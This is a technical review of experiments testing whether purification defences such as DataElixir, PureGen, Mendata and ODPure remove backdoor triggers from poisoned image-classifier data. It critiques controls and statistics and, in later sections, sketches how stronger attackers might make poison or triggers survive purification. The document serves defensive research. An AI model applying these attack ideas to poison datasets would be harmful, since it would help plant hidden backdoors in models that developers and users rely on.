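| P(x) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| T(x) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(T(x)) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

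For the blurry purifier, the effect is (4.0 − 3.8) − (3.9 − 3.7) = 0. The 4% is almost entirely purification damage, and the model trained on clean data makes the same mistakes. For the sharp purifier, the effect is (4.0 − 1.0) − (1.1 − 1.0) = 2.9 percentage points, or about 260 of 9,000 test images. The original trigger has no effect on either model, so this is a second backdoor rather than a weak response from the original one. The attack is poor, but strengthening the residual pattern might improve it.

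The tester should publish all eight numbers, because the subtraction can hide a related problem. DataElixir purifies only suspicious images that carry the suspected target label. If those images kept the label "airplane", the model could learn to classify any image with the soft look of a purified one as an airplane. An attacker could then get any picture classified as an airplane by purifying it, without adding a trigger. In the table, b would be far above f, yet the formula could still give zero. Correct relabelling prevents this for dirty-label poison but not for clean-label poison.

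Strengthened patterns need extra care because a strong enough change will confuse any model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that a high success rate for an attack on inputs may only show that the attack has damaged the image. The tester can use two of their controls by counting only errors that produce the target label, as ASR already does, and leaving out images that any of the compared models got wrong before the attack. The tester should also try the same strengthened patterns on the model trained on clean data.

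A test must also be able to find a backdoor when there is one. To check this with a diffusion purifier, the tester can set the number of noising steps to zero, so that P(T(x)) equals T(x). The formula should then return roughly the original attack's success rate. Raising the number of steps in stages shows where the effect disappears and how much margin the defender's usual setting leaves.

A model trained on clean data also shows how a defence behaves when there is no attack. Abad and colleagues found that studies often report too little about this.

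### Variation between training runs

On 9,000 test images, an ASR of 4% has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 9,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The second-backdoor effect combines four ASRs. In the sharp-purifier example, if the four were independent, the effect's standard error would be just under 0.3 points, about a tenth of a 2.9-point effect. The actual standard error is probably smaller because all four ASRs are measured on the same images.

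But this figure accounts only for the choice of test images. Repeating the experiment also changes the purifier's random noise and the initial weights for training, which can shift the results by far more than 0.3 points.

This variation can be large for ordinary backdoors. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), an attack that turned one CIFAR-10 class into another succeeded 58% of the time, with a spread of 18 percentage points either way. For a small network trained on flower photographs, the rate was 13%, with a spread of 14 points. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) also found that the same attack sometimes worked and sometimes failed on small models but worked consistently on larger ones.

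An average can hide large differences between training runs. Suppose that five runs give second-backdoor effects of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 13.5 points. The mean is 2.9, but the attack did almost nothing in four runs and worked fairly well in the fifth. A developer usually trains the final model once and would want to know how likely that run is to turn out like the fifth. The tester should therefore report every run and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between runs.

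A few training runs cannot rule out a backdoor that forms only some of the time. If it forms in 45% of runs, five independent runs will produce no backdoor about one time in twenty. With the same one-in-twenty risk of error, 50 runs without a backdoor rule out rates above roughly 6%.

Results also depend on which images and classes are tested. *MetaPoison* (2020) studies poison that makes a model mislabel one particular image. The poison's success varied widely between target images of the same class, even after averaging over repeated training runs. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) averages its backdoor results over ten trials with randomly chosen pairs of classes. This average fairly represents a typical attack, but an attacker who can choose the target label will choose the one that works best. If the effect is 20 points for one class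 and zero for the other nine, the average is only 2 points.

The tester should report the worst class alongside the average. The highest of ten noisy results tends to be too high by chance, so the tester should find the worst class in one set of runs and measure it again in new ones. Five runs for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes require 50 models trained on poisoned data. Five models trained on clean data are enough for comparison with all ten classes, because the tester can count how often they assign each label. Training can be quick, as with Hong and colleagues' 15-second models, but purification takes longer. In DataElixir, generating the purified candidates takes about 65% of the total running time.

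### Poison rate, trigger strength and relabelling

A test at a single poison rate can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold for a working backdoor. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, a sine-wave trigger was extremely effective with only 2% of the data poisoned, while a random square had middling success even at impractically high rates. The number of poisoned images matters as well as their share. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 300 poisoned images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75 poisoned images, the attack stayed effective until the dataset reached a million images, then weakened.

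Testing a range of poison rates and trigger strengths shows the levels at which a second backdoor starts to work. It also helps to tell whether a small effect comes from a real second backdoor or from damage caused by purifying the test images. A backdoor's effect should usually grow as the attacker poisons more images, perhaps quite suddenly, whereas the effect of the damage should stay about the same. The range can include unrealistically high values, because they show whether the defence is close to failing.

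The sweep should cover more than one dataset. In more than 3,000 experiments, Abad and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness varies substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack. They also report that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K.

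Finally, the tester should run the whole comparison with relabelling on, as a developer would use the defence, and again with it off, to test the rewriting alone. With relabelling off, 5,000 images in the white-patch example would keep the wrong label "airplane", and those labels could affect the model even if no trace of the patch remained. The comparison model should then be trained with the same 5,000 wrong labels on images that never had a patch, so that the trigger is the only difference between the two datasets.

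## The direct experiment on purified triggers

Only one published experiment seems to have directly tested for a second backdoor. Zhou and colleagues used DataElixir to purify test images containing triggers, then showed them to a model trained on data purified the same way. The model assigned the target label to between 3.1% and 4.5% of the images, depending on the attack. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the second backdoor is "ineffective".

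These rates are low, but they are three to seven times the rates for the original triggers, and the paper reports no control that could explain the increase. DataElixir changes labels as well as images, and the new labels may have done more to prevent a second backdoor than the changes to the images did.

### How DataElixir cleans a dataset

DataElixir needs only a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures, with no verified clean samples or knowledge of the attack. It begins by training a classifier, the victim model, on the poisoned dataset. The victim model learns the backdoor, which makes it useful for finding poisoned images. When purification removes the white square from a bird labelled "airplane", the victim model should change its prediction from "airplane" to "bird". Its prediction for a real airplane should stay the same.

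The cleaning then has four stages:

1. DataElixir puts every training image through five rounds of noising and denoising, with 150 steps each way. It keeps the images from the last ten denoising steps of each round, which gives 50 candidates per sample, and the victim model labels them all.
2. It counts how often the second most common label appears among the 50. A count of five or more means that the prediction changed along the way, and the sample is suspicious. If the count is lower, the sample is benign when the candidates agree with its given label and poisoned when they agree on a different one. A patched bird that came out as "airplane" 12 times and "bird" 38 times would be suspicious.
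3. It looks for the target label among the poisoned and suspicious samples. Images with a false "airplane" label turn back into nine different classes, so "airplane" stands out by its number of such samples and by how mixed their predictions are. On the poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets, the target label had an average outlier score of 5.4, against a threshold of 2. No label passed the threshold on clean CIFAR-10.
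4. It chooses a new image and a new label for each poisoned or suspicious sample that carries the target label. All other samples stay as they were.

In the last stage, DataElixir gives each poisoned sample the label its candidates agree on. For the suspicious samples, it trains a replacement model on the data cleaned so far and compares the model's prediction for each sample with the most common label among that sample's candidates. If the two match, the sample gets that label and joins the training data. DataElixir then fine-tunes the replacement model and uses it to label the remaining suspicious samples.

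DataElixir ranks the 50 candidates from nearest to farthest from the original image and uses the one at the 80% mark as the new image. The distance is based on both the pixels and the victim model's internal features. (The printed formula adds two similarity scores, so the ranking has to be reversed to work as described.) Choosing a heavily altered version should weaken any trace of the trigger, but it may also damage the picture.

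### Results with the original triggers

Zhou and colleagues ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with a standard poison rate of 10%. Without a defence, the triggers succeeded 97.36% of the time on average. DataElixir cut this to 1.51%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 93.09% to 93.35%. Four competing methods left average success rates between 12% and 86%. DataElixir also kept the success rate low on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes (0.79%), and on photographs of faces (0.37%).

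After DataElixir, the white square of BadNets, a standard patch attack, succeeded 0.73% of the time. Ordinary errors could produce about the same rate. A model with 93.35% accuracy mislabels 6.65% of images, and if those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 0.74% of images receive the target label by accident. There is therefore little sign that the original backdoor survived.

The paper reports that DataElixir detected 97.92% of the poisoned samples. A sample counts as detected when its label changes, so this figure does not show whether the trigger is gone from the image.

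### The test with purified triggers

Zhou and colleagues ran this adaptive test for five of the eight attacks. In the test, the attacker purifies triggered test images the way DataElixir would. In the table, missed images are those that kept the target label, out of about 5,000 poisoned images.

| Attack | Trigger | Missed images | ASR, original trigger | ASR, purified trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
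| BadNets | White square | 30 | 0.73% | 3.12% |
| Blended | Pattern blended over the image | 41 | 1.11% | 3.77% |
| SSBA | Hidden pattern, different for each image | 69 | 1.31% | 4.46% |
| IA | Pattern generated for each image | 31 | 0.58% | 4.06% |
| LIRA | Faint change made by a trained network | 60 | 0.80% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 30 | 1.00% | Not tested |
| LF | Smooth pattern without fine detail | 213 | 4.61% | Not tested |

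The eighth attack, a clean-label method called LC, had an ASR of 1.91% with its original trigger, and the adaptive test left it out too.

These ASRs must exclude images from the target class, because including them would have added almost ten points. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 other test images, so the increase of 2.4 to 3.5 points means roughly 215 to 315 more images received the target label. The choice of test images cannot explain a difference that large. The paper calls the rates "slightly higher" than before, but gives only one figure per attack and no spread across training runs.

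This attack can fairly be called "ineffective" because it fails more than 95% of the time, but the test cannot distinguish a weak second backdoor from none at all.

### Damage from purification

The simplest explanation for the increase is damage from purification. If the resulting mistakes spread evenly over nine wrong labels, a 36% error rate would give an ASR of 4% without any backdoor. Under the same assumption, the five measured ASRs correspond to error rates between 28% and 40%.

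Such error rates are plausible. Yu and colleagues ran DataElixir on triggered CIFAR-10 test images and gave the results to a backdoored model, which classified only 65% to 73% of them correctly. Its error rate was 28.7% for BadNets and 35.2% for Blended. If those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, the ASRs would be 3.2% and 3.9%, close to the 3.12% and 3.77% that Zhou and colleagues measured.

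But the errors were not spread evenly across the labels. The actual ASRs in Yu and colleagues' experiment were 0.96% for BadNets and 0.97% for Blended, and the highest among their five attacks on CIFAR-10 was 2.77%. If Zhou and colleagues' test produced a similar number of errors, and a similarly low share of them went to the target label, damage would explain only about a quarter to a third of the result for these two triggers.

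The comparison is loose. Yu and colleagues used a different network and trained it on unpurified poisoned data. Their accuracy figures also seem to include the target class, because a model that gave every image the target label still scored 10%. The target label matters too, since a damaged bird may look more like an airplane than like a truck, and Zhou and colleagues picked their target labels at random.

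Gentler purification damages images less. *ADBM* reports that a classifier kept about 90.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after a single pass with 100 noising steps. An error rate of 9.5% would give an ASR of only 1.1%. Lee and Kim found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added noising steps or rounds, so five rounds of 150 steps probably cause more errors than that single pass. But several rounds don't necessarily ruin an image. Lee and Kim's purifier used eight rounds, most with 50 noising steps or fewer, and kept 90.2% accuracy when the classifier combined ten purified versions of each image.

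Zhou and colleagues report image-quality scores for the purified datasets that are close to the scores for the original data. But these scores give little information about the images DataElixir purified, because it left roughly nine-tenths of each dataset unchanged.

A proper control for DataElixir would use the clean versions of the same 5,000 images, purified in the same way and given the labels that DataElixir assigned to the poisoned versions. The two training sets would then differ only in whatever the trigger left behind. Running DataElixir on clean CIFAR-10 would not provide this control, because it finds no target label there and would change nothing. The extra purification should be practical. Yu and colleagues measured 15.3 seconds per image for DataElixir on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. At that speed, 5,000 images would take about 21 hours on one GPU, and CIFAR-10 images have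 only a sixty-fourth as many pixels.

### The effect of the new labels

DataElixir's relabelling makes a second backdoor unlikely even if the rewriting leaves clear traces. The labels in its purified CIFAR-10 datasets were 98.10% correct on average. For BadNets the figure was 98.74%, which leaves about 630 wrong labels among 50,000 images, and the paper's other figures show roughly where they are:

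- About 30 poisoned images kept the target label.
- About 400 genuine images of the target class lost their correct label. The paper gives this as a false positive rate of 0.89% of all clean images, but only images with the target label can be relabelled, so it amounts to about one in twelve of them.
- The remaining 200 or so must be poisoned images that moved from the target label to another wrong one.

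Only the 30 missed images help the attacker. If purification left the same faint smudge on all 5,000 poisoned images, 0.6% of the smudged images in the training data would have the target label, compared with about 10% of images overall. The smudge would therefore be evidence against the target label.

The rates are similar for five quite different triggers, between 3% and 4.5%, which also suggests that damage from purification caused most of the errors. There is some evidence against this, since BadNets has the fewest missed images and the lowest rate, while SSBA has the most missed images and the highest rate. But IA doesn't fit that pattern, and five attacks are too few to settle the matter.

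Another result suggests that DataElixir can stop a backdoor without restoring images well. Zhou and colleagues replaced the purifier's diffusion model with one trained on celebrity faces and used it to clean CIFAR-10. The original triggers then succeeded at most 1.36% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell to 89–91%, and the false positive rate rose to 3.5–6.8%. At 6.8%, about 3,000 of the 5,000 genuine images in the target class would have lost their correct label.

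Relabelling had an odd effect on LC, whose poisoned images already have correct labels. DataElixir gave 92.80% of them wrong labels, which separated the trigger from the target label and cut the ASR from 98.98% to 1.91%. Attackers can avoid this effect, as the clean-label attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* still succeeded 78.28% of the time with its original trigger on a CIFAR-10 subset.

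### Samples that DataElixir missed

A missed image can enter the final dataset in two forms. If the victim model predicts the target label for nearly all 50 candidates, DataElixir treats the sample as benign and keeps the original image with its full trigger. Such images are ordinary poison and can preserve the original backdoor. If DataElixir flags the sample as suspicious but still assigns it the target label, it keeps a purified version of the image with that label. Only these purified images can teach the model a second backdoor of the kind tested. The paper does not report how many missed images take each form.

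LF has by far the most missed images, with 213, or 0.43% of the training set. It also has the highest ASR with the original trigger, at 4.61%. Ordinary errors would account for an ASR of only about 0.7%, so LF's original backdoor may have partly survived, probably because its smooth trigger has no fine texture for the noise to break up. This makes LF the most interesting candidate for the adaptive test, but Zhou and colleagues left it out.

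Their experiments with simpler versions of DataElixir show how much depends on missed samples. All of these used BadNets:

| Method | Poison missed | ASR, original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full DataElixir | 0.60% (30 images) | 0.73% |
| Most common label among the candidates | 10.52% (526 images) | 63.63% |
| One round of purification | 59.48% (2,974 images) | 98.44% |

A single round with the standard 150 steps apparently leaves enough of the white square for the victim model to recognise it in most images. This agrees with the large divergence of about 50 nats that remains after the noise. The appendix implies but does not state that the 2,974 missed images entered training in purified form. If they did, a weakened square with the wrong label was enough to implant a backdoor that the full square activates. If DataElixir instead kept the original versions of these images, they were ordinary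 poison.

The 63.63% is more surprising. With 526 images still carrying the target label and about 4,474 carrying others, a trigger that looked the same on all of them should predict almost nothing about the label. But the trigger's strength probably varies. The missed images are likely the ones on which it survived best, so a model could learn that a strong trigger means the target label and a faint trace does not. The same could happen with residual triggers, and then the calculation with the uniform smudge would be too optimistic.

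Detection can also fail badly on other data. When Yu and colleagues used DataElixir to clean test inputs from Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the Blended trigger still succeeded 96.66% of the time. They attribute such failures to DataElixir's detection step, which leaves an image unchanged unless it flags the image as poisoned. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues detected 97.52% of the Blended poison in the training data on Tiny ImageNet.

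The adaptive test may have left out some of the most dangerous samples. Zhou and colleagues compare its results with the replacement model's ASRs, which suggests that they retested that model. DataElixir finishes training the replacement model before it labels the last suspicious samples, so the model never learns from them. The model's predictions for those samples disagreed with the candidates' most common label, and the samples may well include strong traces that keep the target label. A developer who trains a new model on the finished dataset would train it on all of them. New models did no worse against the original triggers, with an average ASR of 1.2%, but the paper gives no results for new models tested with purified triggers.

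### What a stronger attacker could try

The attacker in the test uses standard poison and only purifies the test inputs. If missed images do carry the strongest traces, a stronger attacker could make the test images resemble them. The attacker could purify a triggered image and submit the candidate that keeps the most of the trigger, instead of the heavily altered one that DataElixir would choose, or could amplify the trace. Repeated attempts could also help. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time, although failures on the same image are unlikely to be independent.

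A more ambitious attacker would design the poison so that DataElixir leaves more of it with the target label. In the experiment with the most common label, missing about one poisoned image in ten was enough to create a strong backdoor, although the original trigger activated it. Nobody has shown that such an attack works against the full procedure.

Zhou and colleagues published their paper in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024, and their code is public. Nobody seems to have replicated the adaptive test or run another of the same kind. The closest later experiments either test only the original trigger or purify inputs to a model that already has a backdoor. One of them, the white-patch test in *ODPure*, shows that a purifier can restore much of a model's ordinary performance without removing the trigger. Purification raised the detector's precision score from 4.5% to 44.6%, but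 the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

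## Experiments in which the original trigger survives purification

Most experiments on purified training data test the trained model only with the attacker's original trigger, T(x), and not with the purified version, P(T(x)). A high ASR in such a test usually means that information about the trigger survived purification and the model learned it. A low ASR is harder to interpret because the model may still respond to P(T(x)).

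The results range from under 2% to over 80%. Much of the difference comes from how strong the trigger is, how many images carry it, and whether the purifier rewrites the poisoned images.

### Stronger attacks on PureGen

PureGen rewrites the training images and keeps their labels, so relabelling cannot explain a low ASR. Bhat and colleagues tested it mainly against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. For each target class, Narcissus computes one faint pattern that covers the whole image and contains the features a network associates most strongly with that class. The attacker adds the pattern to 500 training images of the class, or 1% of CIFAR-10, and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern to images from other classes.

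Without a defence, the pattern succeeded 43.95% of the time on average across the ten possible target classes. PureGen's diffusion purifier cut this to 1.64%, and its energy-based purifier to 1.39%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.89% to 90.99% with the diffusion purifier and to 92.92% with the energy-based one.

A model with no backdoor might have a similar ASR. If the two models' ordinary errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, they would produce ASRs of 1.0% and 0.8%. The Narcissus pattern also imitates the target class, so it probably sometimes causes a model trained on clean data to predict that class. The paper doesn't report an ASR for such a model. JPEG compression did nearly as well as PureGen, with an ASR of 1.78% and an accuracy of 92.94%, so this version of the attack is fairly easy to stop.

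In further runs, Bhat and colleagues doubled the strength of the pattern, poisoned ten times as many images, or did both. Each cell below gives the average ASR over the ten target classes, then the ASR for the worst class, both in per cent. The last column shows results for a scheme that alternates short runs of the two purifiers.

| Largest change, share poisoned | No defence | Diffusion | Energy-based | Alternating |
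|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 1% | 40.33 / 90.26 | 1.72 / 3.20 | 1.59 / 3.01 | 1.73 / 3.25 |
| 16/255, 1% | 83.63 / 97.36 | 5.21 / 13.32 | 7.35 / 16.94 | 4.95 / 10.75 |
| 8/255, 10% | 96.27 / 99.97 | 6.38 / 16.29 | 52.48 / 99.86 | 3.75 / 7.74 |
| 16/255, 10% | 99.35 / 99.97 | 69.38 / 89.35 | 77.50 / 90.84 | 53.79 / 81.09 |

The diffusion purifier worked against a stronger pattern or more poison, but not both at once. The alternating scheme did best against the combined attack, but still left an attack success rate of 53.79%. Bhat and colleagues had also tuned this scheme through an extensive search on Narcissus, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do.

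At a 10% poison rate, every image of the target class carries the pattern. An attacker would have to supply the whole class to achieve this, perhaps as the only source of pictures of a rare object. The model can then learn to identify the class from the pattern alone, without learning what the object looks like.

The energy-based purifier's results are the most revealing. At a strength of 8/255, the ASR was 1.59% with 500 poisoned images and 52.48% with 5,000. The purifier cleans each image separately, so adding more poisoned images cannot make it worse at cleaning any one of them. It must therefore have left a trace in both cases, and the model learned the trace only when enough images carried it. Bhat and colleagues may have changed the purifier's settings between runs, since clean accuracy varies in ways that the poison doesn't explain. But they would presumably have purified more heavily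 against the stronger attacks, which would have made the traces fainter. So a low ASR at a 1% poison rate does not show that a purifier has erased the trigger.

This is also good evidence that a model can learn a backdoor from purified images. The full-strength trigger activates this backdoor, so it counts as a surviving original backdoor. Bhat and colleagues did not test purified triggers on the same model, so nobody knows whether those would also activate the backdoor.

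Longer purification lowers the ASR only gradually. Against the 16/255 pattern at a 1% poison rate, doubling the diffusion steps from 75 to 150 lowered the ASR from 7.14% to 4.15%, but also lowered accuracy from 91.04% to 89.60%. These figures come from a diffusion model trained only on the first 250 noising steps, which cannot generate realistic images from scratch but purifies better than one trained on all 1,000. With the latter, the ASR after 150 steps was 5.12% and accuracy was 86.83%.

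Bhat and colleagues also test the trigger at the strength it had in training, although attackers often amplify it at inference. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* doubles the Narcissus pattern when measuring the attack's success and describes this as common practice. Bhat and colleagues' figures may therefore understate the threat, especially where a model has learned the trigger only weakly.

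### What the average hides

Narcissus computes a separate pattern for each class, and some of these patterns work far better than others. Bhat and colleagues also tested a defence called FrieNDs, which adds noise to the training images. With this defence, the attack's ASR averaged 8.32% across classes but was 71.76% for the worst class, so the other nine must have averaged about 1.3%. An attacker who can choose the target class would pick the one with the highest ASR.

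PureGen's results on CIFAR-10 are more even at the lowest attack strength, with worst-class attack success rates (ASR) of 2.83% for diffusion and 2.50% for the energy-based purifier. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, the energy-based purifier left an average ASR of 7.73% and a worst-class ASR of 29.48%. JPEG compression, which did well on CIFAR-10, left an average of 18.89% and a worst class of 92.12%. In the CIFAR-10 runs with 8/255 and 10% poison, the energy-based purifier left the worst class essentially unprotected, with an ASR of 99.86%.

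Each class seems to have had only one training run per setting, so some of the worst-class figures may reflect an unlucky run rather than a class that is easy to attack.

### Which protection PureVQ-GAN's figure measures

Branch and colleagues report that the Narcissus attack, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.64% against PureVQ-GAN. Accuracy was 94.61%, higher than with either PureGen purifier and almost the same as without a defence.

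It isn't clear whether the 1.64% was measured on purified test images. The method calls for purifying each batch of training images and then each test image before classification, but the description of the experiments mentions only training classifiers on purified data. If the test images were also purified, the figure is an ASR on P(T(x)), which would make it a second test for a second backdoor, alongside the one that Zhou and colleagues ran on DataElixir. If they were not, it is an ordinary test with the original trigger. The paper's comparison figures match PureGen's to the last decimal, and PureGen's came from unpurified test images. This slightly favours the second reading, since otherwise the paper would be comparing results from different tests.

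Under either reading, the attack is too weak to distinguish a good purifier from a mediocre one, since even JPEG compression reduced its success rate to 1.78%. Branch and colleagues did not repeat the test with a stronger pattern or more poison, the conditions under which both PureGen purifiers broke down.

They shrank the codebook from 512 stored vectors to 64, and attack success stayed near zero. They take this as a sign that quantisation itself disables the poison, but the smaller code still holds 384 bits, far more than the single bit a trigger needs.

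### Mendata and its reference images

A purifier does not have to be a generative model. The one that Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, proposed makes small changes to untrusted images until, as a group, they resemble a set of reference images that are mostly clean. A developer could collect the reference images from a trusted source or select them automatically from the dataset. Mendata chooses a change δ for each untrusted image x to minimise

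max over h of [ average of h(f(x + δ)) over untrusted images − average of h(f(x)) over reference images ]

Here f is a network pretrained on ImageNet that turns an image into a list of features, and h is a small network that turns those features into a score. The score must not change faster than the features do. With the best possible h, the difference in brackets equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of features into the other.

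Mendata alternates between two steps. It trains h to give untrusted images higher scores than reference images, then adjusts the highest-scoring untrusted images, 5% of them on CIFAR-10, to lower their scores. After at most 30 rounds, it doubles all the changes it has made. It does not change the labels.

Huang and colleagues tested Mendata against Sleeper Agent, the clean-label backdoor that Hong and colleagues also used. The trigger is a patch that does not appear in the poisoned training images. The attacker instead adds faint perturbations of up to 16/255 to these images, chosen so that training on them pushes the model's weights in roughly the direction that would make it give patched images the target label. The purifier therefore has to remove these perturbations. This complicates any test for a second backdoor, because a purified picture of the patch may look nothing like what is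 left in the training images.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 89.47% of the time on CIFAR-10. With about 5,000 clean reference images, Mendata cut this to 2.76%, while accuracy fell from 91.93% to 91.30%. Random noise, tuned to reduce accuracy by about the same amount, left the attack's success rate at 35.76%. On 50 classes from Tiny ImageNet, Mendata cut the success rate from 81.09% to 3.89%.

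These results depend heavily on the reference images, which all go into the final training set unchanged, including any that are poisoned. Huang and colleagues simulated this with about 15,000 reference images. The counts below follow from the detection rates in their simulation.

| Poisoned images in the reference set | ASR after Mendata |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.59% |
| About 30 | 5.70% |
| About 75 | 19.78% |
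| About 105 | 21.79% |
| About 135 | 31.94% |

The untouched poisoned images do not fully explain the increase, because a model trained only on the reference set, which contained 135 of them, had an ASR of 5.02%. The other 365 poisoned images went through Mendata but may have kept enough of their effect to reinforce the untouched ones. Alternatively, the larger dataset may simply have given the model more training steps to learn the attack.

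Results with a real selection method suggest the opposite. This method picks the images in each class whose features best match their label. When it picked 4,000 per class, the reference set contained about 250 poisoned images, yet the ASR after Mendata was 8.44%, lower than the 13.38% for a model trained on the reference images alone. Poisoned images that look typical of their class may also be the least effective poison, in which case the number that remain is a poor predictor of the damage they do.

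Mendata is one of the few purifiers whose designers tested them against an adaptive attack. Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who weakens the perturbations so that the poisoned images already resemble the reference set and Mendata changes them less.

| Largest change | ASR without a defence | ASR after Mendata |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 89.47% | 2.76% |
| 12/255 | 59.54% | 3.37% |
| 8/255 | 36.01% | 8.41% |
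| 4/255 | 6.97% | 3.50% |

The strategy works a little. At 8/255, the attack is much weaker without Mendata, but its success rate against Mendata is three times as high. That rate is still low, and Huang and colleagues conclude that Mendata is robust to the strategy.

But the attacker in this test varies only one parameter. A stronger attacker would include Mendata when computing the perturbations, or try to poison the reference set. The earlier simulation shows that 75 poisoned images in that set can make a large difference. The adaptive test used a clean reference set, so it did not cover reference-set poisoning.

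### A trigger placed in a generator's latent space

The highest survival rates come from InvLBA, an attack described in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. It targets developers who enlarge a small dataset with generated pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the developer has 100 photographs per class and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make four variants of each photograph.

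Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the picture, its latent z. The attack changes the latent partway through generation:

z′ = (1 + w)·z + b

Every poisoned image uses the same values of w and b. The attacker trains these values until a separate classifier gives the resulting images the target label. A limit on the size of the change keeps it hard to see. The attacker poisons about a fifth of the target class, or no more than about 100 of the 5,000 training images. Twenty people who knew what to look for tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five. They were wrong about 80% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

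| Dataset | ASR without a defence | ASR after DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | 98.27% | 78.28% |
| ImageNet subset | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| CelebA subset (faces) | 97.56% | 81.50% |

These figures may not show a trigger surviving diffusion purification, because DataElixir may have left many of the poisoned images unpurified. It keeps the original of any image whose predicted label stays the same after purification. A clean-label poisoned image of an airplane does show an airplane, so the model can still recognise it by its wings if purification removes the trigger. If the trigger remains, the model predicts "airplane" from the trigger. The label is unchanged in both cases, so DataElixir keeps the original image with its full trigger.

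DataElixir may not have found the target label, since 100 poisoned images whose predictions mostly stay the same might not stand out. In that case, the "purified" dataset would be identical to the poisoned one.

The drop of 16 to 21 points suggests that DataElixir changed something, although the paper doesn't report how much results varied across training runs, and small datasets tend to produce variable results. DataElixir can flag clean-label poison, as it did with the older attack LC, which hides the true features of each image so well that predictions change easily. But the InvLBA results don't include a count of the images that DataElixir flagged, rewrote or relabelled, so they show only that DataElixir as a whole fails against this attack, not whether the trigger can survive being rewritten.

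Because the attacker trains w and b to fool a classifier, the trigger might also fool a model that never saw any poison. Part of the 78.28% would then come from an ordinary attack on the input rather than a backdoor. This part is probably small, since a clean model gave even triggered pictures of the target class a confidence of only 0.38 on the ImageNet subset. The evidence still lacks a direct control, which would be the clean model's ASR on triggered images from other classes.

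PureGen would be a clearer test than DataElixir because it rewrites images without first checking whether the prediction changes. If InvLBA's trigger survived PureGen, the trigger itself would have to be hard to erase. There is some reason to expect it to survive, since it has already been through a diffusion model's denoising once and looks like plausible image content.

### Patches, stickers and smooth patterns

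The experiments differ in purifier, task, poison rate and treatment of labels, so we can't reliably rank triggers across them by how well they survive. *ODPure* allows a fairer comparison because it tests several triggers against the same purifier. However, it purifies the inputs of an object detector that already has a backdoor, so it shows which triggers survive purification but doesn't test which ones a model would learn from purified data.

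ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of each picture by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A diffusion-based model repairs each copy, and the detector examines all of them. ODPure then groups overlapping detections of the same class and keeps a group only if it has at least ten members. Real objects should turn up in most copies, while a trigger should work in only a few.

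The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after purification for attacks that make the detector label other objects as "person". COCO and VOC are image datasets of everyday scenes, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN are object detectors.

| Detector and dataset | Chessboard patch | Poké Ball sticker |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, VOC | 87.7% → 2.0% | 95.5% → 19.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 94.6% → 17.4% | 95.1% → 46.0% |
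| YOLO, COCO | 94.6% → 1.5% | 95.4% → 31.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 91.9% → 16.3% | 90.9% → 34.9% |

The sticker survives much better than the chessboard in all four settings. It looks like a real object, and the repair model may restore it as one. A plain white patch survived even better in one COCO setting, where it kept an ASR of 62.3%. According to the paper's main text, ODPure reduces the white patch's success by over 60%, but that cannot be true of this setting, because even a fall from 100% to 62.3% is a reduction of less than 38%.

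The advantage of realistic triggers also depends on the attacker's goal. When the attack made objects disappear from the detector's output, YOLO's ASR on COCO after purification was 25.4% with the chessboard and 26.2% with the sticker. When the attack made the detector report objects that weren't there, ODPure stopped the chessboard attack completely, but the sticker attack still had an ASR between 6.7% and 29.2%.

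In the paper's intermediate results for a single type of blur, the blur alone brought the ASR down to 34.5%. The generative model's repair step lowered it only to 30.0% but raised the detector's precision score from 42.8% to 51.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from blurring the images, and the generative model mainly made them useful again.

ODPure's voting would be hard to apply to training data, because developers normally keep only one version of each image. Voting could help correct the labels, as in DataElixir, but the image they keep might still be a purified copy that contains the trigger.

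Smooth patterns may also be hard to remove. Of the eight triggers that Zhou and colleagues tested on DataElixir, the smooth one, LF, kept the highest attack success rate.

Purifiers that use a description of the image may preserve the trigger in another way. SemPurify, the input purifier of Yu and colleagues, guides its restoration with tags and a list of visual features that it takes from the image before blurring it. In one example, a patch on a photograph of a church added the tags "daylight" and "lead to", which look harmless because they are unrelated to the target label, "dog". But the visual features contain much more detail than the tags and could preserve information about the trigger despite the blur. A trigger that the tagging model can name, such as a sticker of a familiar character, could also appear in the tags and explicitly prompt the restoration to draw it.

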